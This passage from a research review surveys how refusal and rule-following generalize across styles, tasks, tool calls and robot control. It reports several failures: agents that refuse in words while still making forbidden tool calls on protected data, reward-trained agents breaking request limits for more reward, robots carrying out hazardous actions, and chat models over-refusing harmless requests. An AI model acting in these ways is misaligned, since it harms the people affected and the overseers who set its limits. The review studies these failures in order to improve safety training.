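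Another possible explanation is the training data. The style phrases that led to more harmful answers shared more word pairs with OLMo's public instruction-tuning data than the phrases that didn't. A model trained on thousands of harmless requests for lists may learn to treat requests for lists as harmless.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, phrased as requests for lists, as requests for poems or in a mix of styles. Harmful answers became more common in every case, especially when the harmful requests matched the training style. They rose least with the mix of styles. When the tuned models were given harmless requests in each style, helpfulness improved mainly in the training style and generally fell in the others. The loss of harmlessness therefore spread further beyond the training data than the gain in helpfulness did. But Llama was already a chat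 model, so the experiment shows the effect of further tuning, not how far the model's original helpfulness had spread.

### Fifty safety examples in the right style

Xiao and colleagues propose SafeStyle, which adds 50 safety examples in the same style as the harmless training data. They tested it on models tuned with 10,000 harmless instructions in one style. The table shows how many percentage points the harmful-response rate changed on requests in that style. Each cell gives the change with no safety examples, then with ordinary ones in various styles, then with ones in the matching style.

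| Style | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 / +4.4 / −0.7 | +28.0 / −3.2 / −3.6 | +7.5 / −1.1 / −3.8 |
| Poem | +29.1 / +8.0 / −5.2 | +39.4 / +16.6 / −1.5 | +28.2 / +19.4 / −0.6 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 / −13.7 / −50.5 | +13.2 / −6.9 / −34.0 | +16.0 / +11.2 / −10.5 |
| Code | +11.4 / +3.7 / −0.9 | +36.0 / −1.7 / −8.4 | +2.9 / +0.9 / −3.0 |

A rough counterpart to the transfer ratio divides the protection that ordinary examples provide by the protection that matching ones provide. The result is 0.76 to 0.99 for lists, 0.31 to 0.62 for poems and 0.17 to 0.43 for Shakespearean English. Refusal therefore spreads to other styles, but much less to unusual ones.

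Matching examples usually reduced gains in helpfulness only slightly. Llama's win rate on harmless requests for poems rose by 16.6 points with them and 16.8 without. The largest reduction was in Qwen, whose gain in Shakespearean English fell from 12.2 points to 6.5. An alternative method, which limits how much tuning can change the first words of an answer, also kept harmful answers within one point of their original rate in Qwen and Llama, though with smaller gains in helpfulness. With this method, Gemma's rate of harmful answers in Shakespearean English still rose by 26.7 points.

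### Translation, classification and code

*Multitask-Bench* (Jan, Aldahoul and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Multitask Mayhem* (2024), tested three chat models on four tasks, with about 50 harmful prompts for each task. GPT-4o judged whether the model had answered or declined. The table shows the percentage of prompts answered.

| Model | Writing text | Writing code | Translation | Classification |
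|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 12 | 91.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 14.3 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 39.2 | 29.4 | 80.4 |

Refusals were weakest in translation for GPT-4o-mini and in classification for the other two models. But the harmful content differed between tasks. The coding prompts, for instance, asked for malicious programs, while the translation and classification prompts drew largely on collections of hateful or prejudiced statements. A content moderator may have good reason to want a hateful sentence translated, so a model may answer because the request seems legitimate. Only a test with the same content in all four tasks could separate the effect of the task from that of the content.

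The fine-tuning results are more informative because they compare the same prompts before and after a change in training. Jan and colleagues tuned each model on 1,000 harmless examples of one task. They then repeated the tuning with one of two sets of safety examples added, each equal to 20% of the harmless data. One set covered only written text, and the other covered all four tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that Llama answered after tuning with no safety examples, with the written-text set and with the four-task set.

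| Harmless training task | Tested on code | Tested on translation | Tested on classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 33.3 / 0 / 0 | 43.1 / 2 / 0 | 69.1 / 9.1 / 2 |
| Code | 90.2 / 60 / 14 | 100 / 74 / 0 | 90.9 / 67.3 / 18 |
| Translation | 25.5 / 2 / 0 | 98 / 98 / 35 | 91 / 52.7 / 0 |
| Classification | 37.3 / 10 / 0 | 68.6 / 36 / 0 | 87.3 / 41.8 / 16.4 |

Llama answered at most 4% of the prompts that asked for written text, whatever harmless data it was trained on. A test using only these prompts would have missed nearly all the damage.

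Safety examples about written text restored most refusals in the other tasks after tuning on summaries, but they did not increase refusals in translation after tuning on translation. How far refusal spreads therefore depends heavily on the harmless data used with the safety examples. Safety examples covering four tasks worked better almost everywhere. With them, Llama still answered nearly all harmless requests, but the share Gemini answered fell by about 12 percentage points after tuning on summaries or translation.

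Safety can also fail to carry over from open questions to multiple choice. *Fake Alignment* (2023) reports that older chat models did almost perfectly on safety questions they answered in their own words, but some did poorly when they had to pick the safe option from a list. The same models did well on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. This fits the usual claim, since competence carried over to the new format and safety did not. But picking the safest option tests how well a model judges answers, not whether it refuses a request.

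### Instruction following with unfamiliar conditions

Like IndicIFEval, the standard English test IFEval checks whether models meet conditions such as a minimum number of words. It has 25 kinds. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces 58 new kinds, such as using two statements for every question, and a second test, IFBench, built from them. The table follows Tülu 3 8B, an open model, through three stages of training. AlpacaEval gives a win rate on ordinary requests.

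| Stage | IFEval, familiar conditions | IFBench, new conditions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% |
| After DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| After reinforcement learning on conditions | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |

The transfer ratio from familiar to new conditions was 0.58 for DPO and 1.72 for reinforcement learning. The second ratio was so high partly because the IFEval score had little room left to rise. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, also trained the model on 29 further kinds of condition, none of them in IFBench, and Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on a wider variety of conditions improved generalization.

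They conclude that most models overfit to the familiar conditions. The gap between the two tests doesn't prove this, because they also chose the new conditions to be difficult. They got clearer evidence by changing only the numbers in familiar conditions. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models whose training included that range.

The fall in the AlpacaEval score is stronger evidence against the idea that instruction following had spread. The model had learned to satisfy conditions even when that meant doing the task worse. Given a mathematics problem and a list of words to include, one model trained this way only repeated the words. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's score to the training signal, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score was only 30%, less than five points above its level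 after DPO.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 7B. Training on the conditions from Pyatkin and colleagues' training set raised the model's IFBench score by 16.0 points but lowered its scores on two broader tests by 1.8 and 0.8 points. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5. The paper's own training data, which also rewards covering the topic, avoided this collapse. It raised the score on the paper's own test from 42.3% to 82.2%, but the gain on four outside tests was at most 1.1 points, a transfer ratio below 0.03.

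The gains from some training data do transfer. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 examples with detailed marking criteria written by experts. The model's scores rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests. The training examples were single requests, yet the largest gains came in longer conversations.

Current models do much better on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% in 2025, while Grok 4.3 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* in November 2026, at 83.3%. But the conditions have been public since 2025, so developers may have trained newer models on similar ones. The form of a request still matters. In Goldstein and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 96% when each condition applied to one section of a document and 71% when the conditions applied to the whole document.

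Instruction following is therefore less general than usually claimed. Like refusal, it can improve a lot on the form used in training but hardly at all on others.

### The same instruction in other words

Strong models handle simple rewording much better. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on nine variations of each IFEval prompt. Three variations reworded the prompt, three added a condition, and three slightly changed the condition or the task. GPT-5 succeeded on 95.9% of the original prompts, but on the original and all nine variations for only 78.4% of prompts.

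The drop looks large because the second score is much stricter. Ten independent attempts, each with a 95.9% chance of success, would all succeed only 66% of the time, so GPT-5 was more consistent than independent attempts would be. When only the wording changed, it got the original and all three variations right in 90.4% of cases. Smaller models were far less reliable. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% on the originals to 22.2% on all ten versions.

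Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on general instructions slightly lowered its consistency, while fine-tuning on variations similar to those in the test steadily raised it. The SafeStyle training results were similar, so for both behaviours, examples close to the tested form worked better than general ones.

### Training on the answer instead of the request

There are too many possible forms to add examples for each one. OpenAI's safe-completion training scores the safety of the answer instead of teaching the model which requests to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using two requests for the same technical details. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse in the usual way, answered the one phrased like an engineering question and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording.

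In safe-completion training, reward models give each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because its helpfulness score, h, is low. The model can get a higher reward by explaining why it won't help and suggesting a safe alternative, or by giving general information without the dangerous details.

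Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The scale favours safe-completion training because a plain refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one.

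Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, broadly agreed. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

Scoring answers might make harmlessness depend less on a request's wording, because dangerous details are the same whether or not the question sounds innocent. The improvement on requests with unclear intent is consistent with this. But the model still has to recognize harmful details in a poem, a translation or a program. Yuan and colleagues report no test on styles, tasks or languages kept out of the safety training. Testing their two models on Xiao and colleagues' requests, in styles left out of that training, would show whether the new method generalizes further.

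## From written refusals to tool calls and robots

A model can be given a list of tools, such as a search of patient records or a bank transfer. It can then reply to a request with text, with a tool call (a structured command that software carries out) or with both. To refuse, it must withhold the call as well as write a refusal. Refusal training mostly teaches models what to write, so its effect on their tool calls depends on how well it transfers from text.

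### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often a model refuses in words and acts anyway. Six leading models played assistants in drug safety, finance, education, personnel, law and computer infrastructure. They had simulated tools and received requests for protected data, such as patient records. Most requests added some pressure, for example a false claim of authority or an invented emergency. The measure is

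gap rate = runs with both a refusal in the final answer and a forbidden tool call / all runs.

A refusal counts only if the answer reveals no protected data. Each model worked under three sets of standing instructions: one was neutral, one told it to check whether an action was authorized, and one urged it to use its tools. The table gives percentages of runs in that order.

| Model | No forbidden call | Refused in words but made the call |
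|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 / 95 / 74 | 2 / 1 / 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 / 73 / 16 | 21 / 7 / 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 / 57 / 24 | 4 / 5 / 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 / 38 / 50 | 4 / 7 / 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 / 64 / 25 | 8 / 6 / 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 / 60 / 15 | 7 / 4 / 8 |

Even under the safety instructions, the models refused in words and made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. The rate is low partly because most runs with a forbidden call didn't end in a clean refusal, and a model that never refuses has a gap of zero. When the instructions urged tool use, 79.3% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 refused also included a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% for Claude.

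Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the answer that came after all the tool calls, so a model could have fetched the data, noticed that it was protected and then declined to pass it on. The call would still be a violation, but the refusal would have come too late to prevent it. The benchmark also doesn't test models without tools, so it can't show whether a model would have refused the same request in chat.

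Claude made no tool call in 74% of its runs under neutral instructions. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement. But most of the tools gave access to sensitive data, and good judgement on a forbidden request would also mean making no call.

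Results on legitimate requests could distinguish between the two explanations. The benchmark includes 3,887 runs with such requests, but Cartagena and Teixeira used them only to check for false alarms, which occurred in 3.8% of runs. Claude had none, but a model that never used its tools would also have none. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the models completed the legitimate tasks, so it shows that refusal is unreliable but provides little evidence about helpfulness.

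### The same requests in chat and with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares tool use with chat directly. It uses 2,304 prompts on finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. The prompts come in groups of three that make the same request in ordinary chat, to an assistant with tools, and to an assistant with tools under added pressure. A program checked each tool call for 20 forbidden actions. The last two columns show how often a model made an unsafe call on requests it had refused in chat.

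| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The largest gap, 66%, occurred in one model when prompts added pressure. With ordinary prompts, the gap ranged from 10% to 52%, and adding pressure made little difference in most models. A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor predictor of its gap, since Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat but Qwen's gap was more than twice as large.

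Gupta and colleagues counted tool calls on harmless requests. Command R called a tool on 40% of them and Llama on 83%, so Command R's gap is small partly because it seldom uses tools. Nobody scored whether the calls were useful, so these rates don't measure how often the models completed the task.

The prompts also differ in wording. Those for the assistant with tools often name a particular tool, while the chat prompts never do. A change of wording alone can make refusals fail, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the tools.

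Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept each request fixed and changed the surrounding instructions step by step. Eight open models refused 73% to nearly 100% of harmful requests in chat. Giving them tools and an instruction to use them lowered refusal by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Telling a model that it was an autonomous assistant had little effect by itself, but showing it the tools lowered refusal even when it was instructed to answer in prose. In the cleaner of two versions of this test, showing the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop.

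The high refusal rates in chat were not very selective, since by an automatic count the models also rejected 5% to 53% of the harmless partner requests as harmful. Part of the drop in refusals when tools are added could therefore be a loss of needless refusals. The scoring also differed. A language model judged the chat answers, while a program checked for the forbidden call when tools were present.

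The drop also appears for rules unrelated to dangerous knowledge. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, told two models that no bank transfer could exceed $1,000. Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rule in text. With a transfer tool, it broke the rule or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but Mistral 7B broke the rule there in up to 18% of cases. The experiment measured only violations, so it doesn't show how well either model handled permitted transfers.

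### Why a weaker refusal signal is not the whole explanation

To look for a cause inside their five models, Gupta and colleagues found each model's refusal direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless chat prompts. They then measured how strongly a prompt activated that direction just before the model began its reply. With tools present, this signal was weaker in every model except Llama. A weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls. In pairs of one run with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

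The weaker signal does not appear to be the whole cause, because restoring it left most unsafe calls unchanged in every model except Gemma. Setting the signal in each tool run to its level on the matching chat prompt reversed 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. It reversed 90% in Gemma, though Gemma had made unsafe calls on only 13% of prompts. Most reversals happened because the model stopped calling tools, not because it made a safer call. Llama is further evidence against a single cause, because it made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat even though its signal had not measurably weakened.

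This argument depends on the signal having been measured correctly. Removing the direction should make a model refuse less in chat, but it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Refusal may also depend on several directions, in which case restoring one would repair only part of it. It is also unclear why Llama's rate of unsafe calls before any intervention was 29% in the main test but 61% in the sample for this experiment. The results rule out a weakening of this one signal as a full explanation in most of the models, but there could still be a single cause that the researchers failed to capture.

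Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from the models' activations whether a request was harmful when tools were present. But when requests appeared equally harmful in the activations, the models refused them in chat and often complied when they had tools, as if the threshold for refusing had risen.

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace much of the problem to the format of the tool list. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an assistant with tools. Its chat refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.927 in chat and 0.740 with tools, where 0.5 is chance. Rewriting the tool descriptions from structured code into plain text raised the score to 0.885. Keeping the structure but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776.

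Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn during tool training to treat structured descriptions as a cue to act. If so, one cause in training could have several effects inside the model. Nobody has yet traced the gap to a stage of training, and Rodríguez and colleagues say that their experiments can't.

### Harmless tool tasks in the same models

Pan and colleagues also tested four models with tools on 176 harmful requests and 176 similar harmless ones. On average, the models refused 23.8% of the harmful requests, and their overall accuracy of 60.9% implies that they handled about 98% of the harmless ones correctly. They were far more reliable on harmless requests than on harmful ones, but without chat results for the same requests, we can't tell how much either behaviour changed.

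Pan and colleagues propose a safeguard in which the model first judges the request using plain-text tool descriptions. It raised refusals of harmful requests to 70.6% but, by the same arithmetic, lowered correct handling of harmless ones to about 89%.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, compared harmful and harmless uses of a tool that fetches web pages. They gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a page's address and either a harmful task or a request to summarize the page. The models called the tool on 95% to 100% of the harmless requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. They also wrote a refusal alongside a third of the harmful calls. Mistral 7B seldom fetched the page for a harmful request, but it still gave a harmful answer from memory to most of those requests.

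They then trained the models to refuse in plain text and tested the effect on tool calls. This comes closer to measuring transfer than any comparison of finished models. The training data paired 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers, and it contained no tool calls. The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. All three models still called the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Refusals learned in text can therefore carry over to actions without making a model avoid tools in general.

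The results for the other four models were less clean. Llama 3.2 3B's tool-call rate on harmless requests fell to 80.7%. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5 produced broken output. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance or the training settings could explain why some models succeeded and others failed. Calculating a transfer ratio would also require knowing how much the same training increased written refusals.

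### Robot control

Controlling a robot takes a model further from chat, because the model has to recognize objects and anticipate physical consequences. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a two-armed robot and in a simulation of it. Each of the five tasks pairs a short instruction with a hazard. One instruction is to put a can on a burner, but the can holds compressed air. Three others involve a screwdriver and a toaster, a lithium power bank and a pot of water, and two cleaning products that are dangerous to mix. The fifth instruction is to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which is a doll.

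| What the model produces | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
| A written plan for a robot it controls | 84% |
| A program for the robot, without camera images | 25% |
| Gripper movements, from camera images | 19% |
| Gripper movements, from images and a list of the objects | 18% |
| Joint angles, from camera images | 19% |

These figures come from the simulation. On the real robot, the six models that controlled the gripper refused 18% of 612 trials, and the three that set joint angles refused 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none of its trials on the real robot.

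The written requests named the objects, while a model working from images had to identify them. This difference alone can't explain the drop in refusals, because the rate stayed at 18% when the model also got the list of objects. With the same list, the models refused most requests for written plans for the burner, toaster and power bank tasks but never refused to carry out the tasks. For the doll task, however, both Claude models gave a user instructions every time, but models refused it in 18 of 35 simulated robot trials with gripper control.

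Transcripts from the real robot suggest that much of the failure came from models not recognizing the danger. Most often, they misidentified the dangerous object. In other cases they identified it but didn't think through the consequences. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on both cleaning products in 21 of 22 trials with gripper control and went ahead in 18 of those. In the 174 burner trials where a model complied, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models bring up these dangers in text. In such cases the models became less competent as well as less likely to refuse, since they used less of what they knew when acting than when writing a plan. In a few trials GPT-5.6 Sol recognized the doll and stabbed it anyway, although it had refused in every text sample.

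Sun and colleagues note that each task had only one wording and that the groups of trials were small, with five for each combination of model, task and type of control in the simulation. A language model labelled the simulated trials. If the models suspected a test, they may have refused more often than usual, so refusal rates in ordinary use could be even lower.

The experiment included no legitimate robot tasks, so it shows that refusal transfers weakly but not whether helpfulness transfers better. Other studies have tested one of the seven models, GPT-6 Astra, on legitimate tasks, with mixed results. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), it succeeded in 92.1% of 800 simulated episodes. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), it averaged 22.5% on a different set of tasks, which still beat the best publicly ranked system. The Galbot Team,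 a robotics group, found in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) that it often made good decisions about a task but controlled the robot unreliably. Adding harmless versions of the five tasks to Sun and colleagues' test, with the same robot and objects, would show whether the models that fail to refuse can also do the legitimate work.

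## Safe and unsafe teachers compared on unseen tasks

Refusals learned in chat often fail once a model has tools, but the experiments that found this can't show whether safe behavior is harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do the tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly. They used one teacher that carried out tasks while following safety rules and another that only carried out the tasks. They trained a separate student to copy each teacher, then measured how closely each student matched its teacher on familiar and new tasks. The two students did about equally well on familiar tasks, but the safe teacher's student did much worse than the other on new ones.

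The paper calls the second teacher "unsafe". It ignores safety but doesn't set out to do harm, so "task-only" is a more accurate name.

### Customer records

In the language-model experiment, GPT-5.2 served as both teachers. It operated customer-record software by clicking buttons and filling in forms. The 30 tasks were templates, such as creating an account with a given name, phone number and state. As the safe teacher, GPT-5.2 also had seven rules in its instructions. Two of them were to notify the user before saving personal data or a large deal, and to warn the user if a new contact had neither a phone number nor an email address. The other five required a warning just before it entered a suspicious value, such as a due date earlier than the start date.

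Both students were copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model. They learned from 24 of the tasks and were tested on the other six. The table shows how often a student's action did not exactly match its teacher's, averaged over eight training runs.

| Teacher | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16.48% | 25.94% | 9.46 |
| Task-only | 15.77% | 16.93% | 1.16 |

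These errors include correct warnings in slightly different words and wrong clicks unrelated to safety, so they don't measure safety violations. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions across all tasks, and the task-only teacher took 2,349. If the 324 extra actions were mostly warnings, warnings made up about 12% of the safe teacher's actions. That is more than the 9-point difference between the students on new tasks, so warnings alone could explain the whole difference. The safe student may have left the warnings out or only phrased them differently. Slutzky and colleagues had programs that check the rules automatically, but they report no violation rates for the students.

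The prompts also helped the task-only student more. Every prompt described the task, which told that student what to do in a new case, but none included the seven rules, so the safe student had to work them out from its teacher's actions. A third teacher that followed arbitrary rules could show how much this mattered. The benchmark behind the experiment originally had such rules, such as filling in the job title before the first name, but the researchers dropped them because breaking them does no harm. If the third teacher's student had just as much trouble applying its rules to new tasks, the difficulty would come from learning unstated rules of any kind and have little to do with safety.

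### A simulated quadcopter

In another experiment, the students were small neural networks that flew a simulated four-rotor drone to a target position. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes on the way. Another had trained against an adversary that pushed the drone with a force of up to 20% of its weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and were then tested on 10 new ones.

The error is the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's rotor commands, divided by the squared size of the teacher's commands and multiplied by 10,000. The last column shows the error without the squaring and the multiplication.

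| Teacher | Familiar targets | New targets | Typical deviation on new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, avoids the cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 | 12% |
| Safe, withstands pushes | 0.71 | 194.16 | 14% |
| Task-only | 0.33 | 24.81 | 5% |

All three students did far worse on new targets, so the ability to fly to a target didn't transfer perfectly either. The students of the safe teachers deviated two to three times as much as the task-only student. The paper doesn't report how often a student entered a forbidden cube, so the practical effect of a 12% deviation is unknown.

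The cubes may explain the difference. Two neighbouring targets need nearly the same flight when there are no obstacles, but when a cube is in the way, a small change in the target can switch the best route from one side of the cube to the other. A student that has seen only one of the targets would then have learned little that helps it reach the other.

### How steeply the right behaviour changes

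Slutzky and colleagues make this idea precise for a simple control problem. In one dimension, the system follows the rule

next x = a·x + b·u + d·w.

x is the system's deviation from its resting point, u is the controller's action and w is an outside disturbance. The number a, which lies between −1 and 1, determines how much of a deviation remains after one step if the controller does nothing. Each step adds a penalty of q·x² + r·u², where q weights the deviation and r weights the action.

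The value of q defines the task. The best action is always a multiple of the deviation, u = k·x, so a single number, k, describes the right behaviour for a task. The task-only controller uses the k with the lowest average cost under random disturbances, while the safe controller uses the k with the lowest cost under the worst disturbance of a given total size.

Generalization depends on how fast k changes as q changes. The Lipschitz constant is the largest change in a mapping's output per unit of change in its input, which here is the mapping's steepest slope. Suppose a student has learned the right k for one task and has to predict it for another whose q differs by 0.1. If the Lipschitz constant is 2, the two values of k differ by at most 0.2. If it is 20, they can differ by as much as 2, so the student needs training tasks ten times closer together to keep the same limit on the difference.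 When a task consists of many numbers instead of one, the student needs ten times as many training tasks along every dimension.

Theorem 1 in the paper compares the two Lipschitz constants, written L, in any number of dimensions. The quantities a, b, q and r become matrices, and ‖A‖ is the most that the matrix A can stretch a vector. Under three technical conditions,

L(safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4 · ‖B‖² · ‖R⁻¹‖)) · L(task-only).

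The alignment factor α is at most 1 and measures how nearly the extremes of A, B and R fall in the same direction. In one dimension there is only one direction, so α = 1. With ‖B‖ = 0.5 and ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1, the factor in front of L(task-only) is 1/(3‖A‖). At ‖A‖ = 0.1, the safe mapping is at least 3.3 times as steep as the task-only one. At ‖A‖ = 0.35, the factor is 0.95, so the safe mapping is no longer guaranteed to be steeper.

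The bound is weak because the last step of its proof drops a factor of 1/(1 − ‖A‖). Keeping that factor would raise the 0.95 to 1.47. In one dimension, the slopes can be calculated exactly. The steepest slope is |a|·|b| / (r(1 − a²)) for the task-only controller and |b| / (r(1 − |a|)) for the safe one. The safe mapping is therefore 1 + 1/|a| times as steep, which is 11 times when |a| is 0.1 and 3.9 times when it is 0.35. The task-only controller can leave most small deviations to fade by themselves, while the safe one has to allow for a disturbance that keeps pushing in the same direction.

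But a steep mapping isn't always hard to learn. In one dimension, the safe controller's k changes linearly with q until the controller cancels a deviation in a single step, and then stays constant. A student biased toward this shape could learn it from a few tasks, however steep the line. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that the Lipschitz constant is only a proxy for how hard it is to generalize.

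The researchers therefore also trained neural networks on the ten-dimensional problem, using about 64,000 tasks, each specified exactly and paired with the right controller. On new tasks, the networks' error was 1,265.53 for the safe controller and 14.16 for the task-only one, on the same scale as for the quadcopter. This is stronger evidence than the theorem because it measures generalization directly. But the researchers had to search numerically for each safe controller, and small errors in that search would also make the mapping from tasks to safe controllers look irregular and hard to learn.

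### From control theory to language models

The customer-record experiment is consistent with the theory but does not test it, because nobody measured how steeply the right actions change from one task to the next. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two tasks described in words. The unstated rules could have produced the same result even if the safe mapping were no steeper.

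Safety in this experiment also meant carrying out extra duties during a legitimate task. Both teachers completed every task in the training data, and neither had to refuse one. Thousands of harmful requests call for much the same short refusal, so the right behaviour hardly changes from one to the next. But it changes abruptly between harmful and harmless requests, which can differ by a single word. A theorem about controllers that respond gradually doesn't show whether this abrupt change is harder to learn than ordinary help.

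The experiment's small size also matters. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 24 tasks and changed only a small set of added weights. A larger model may already be able to identify an email address ending in ".test" as fake and may learn to warn the user from only a few examples. Developers also train their models on far more tasks, so a new task differs less from the nearest one in training.

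Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more safety training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough, because the difficulty is partly inherent in safety. Their control experiments support this for the systems they studied. For language models, the evidence is one small experiment that did not separate the effect of safety from that of unstated rules.

### Respect for permissions on new tasks

Xinjie Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, got a more encouraging result by training Qwen3.5-4B through trial and error on tasks with simulated tools, with the rules in its instructions. In one kind of task, the model had to complete computing jobs using an outside service, and its instructions limited how many requests it could send. It could always reach the basic goal within the limit, but extra requests produced more finished work, so breaking the limit could earn more reward than any permitted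 strategy.

Shen used reinforcement learning to train two versions of the model on two kinds of task with limited resources. One version received only the reward for its work. The other received the same reward, minus 1 if it broke a rule at any point, even if it later corrected the violation. The table shows the percentage of runs without a violation on new tasks.

| Test | Before training | Reward only | Reward with penalty |
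|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on total requests, as in training | 72.9 | 25.0 | 91.7 |
| A separate limit for each account | 65.6 | 18.8 | 84.4 |
| Publishing rules that change midway | 67.2 | 53.1 | 89.1 |
| Changing rules and withdrawn permissions | 42.2 | 45.3 | 56.3 |

In the last two tests, the model had to publish a finished product with a valid test report and approval, a task it had not been trained on. Partway through, the product's owner changed the requirements, so any earlier report or approval no longer counted.

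Relative to the first row, the penalty's gain over the untrained model has transfer ratios of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.75 in the other three rows. These ratios are rough because each percentage comes from 48 to 96 runs. The paper's main comparison is with the reward-only model, which makes the penalty look more effective. On the changing publishing rules, for example, the penalty-trained model beat the reward-only model by 36 points and the untrained model by 22.

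The effects of training persisted when the limits were reworded. Across two wordings and three levels of restriction, violations that earned more than any permitted strategy occurred in 10 of 288 runs before training, 135 after reward-only training and 1 after training with the penalty.

The model also became more useful. When the instructions allowed more requests, the work it completed rose from 83% to 97% of the maximum on the trained kind of task, and from 81% to 99% on tasks with separate limits for each account. Both helpfulness and respect for the rules therefore carried over to the new kind of limit. On the publishing tasks, all three versions did all the work, so helpfulness could not improve.

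Respect for permissions transferred less well in other cases. When permissions could also be withdrawn and restored, the penalty-trained model still broke a rule in nearly half its runs. Results also varied when Shen set the same publishing task in different industries. The model finished without a violation in 42 of 48 warehouse runs, but only 22 of 48 public-services runs.

The clearest failure came in a separate experiment, in which Shen trained models only on repairing and certifying software, then tested them on dividing a limited budget over time. The model trained with the penalty broke the budget rules in 39 of 62 runs, as often as before training. It broke them in the most profitable way slightly less often, in 17 runs instead of 20. The amount of work it did when it had a larger budget hardly changed, rising from 63% to 65%.

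This apparent limit on how far safety training can spread may reflect how little bad behaviour the penalty had to correct on the repair tasks, where the untrained model broke a rule in only 1 of 48 runs. Reward-only training led to violations in all 48 repair runs and raised the number in the budget task from 39 to 46 of 62. In that pair of tasks, violations had more room to rise than to fall.

### How both results can hold

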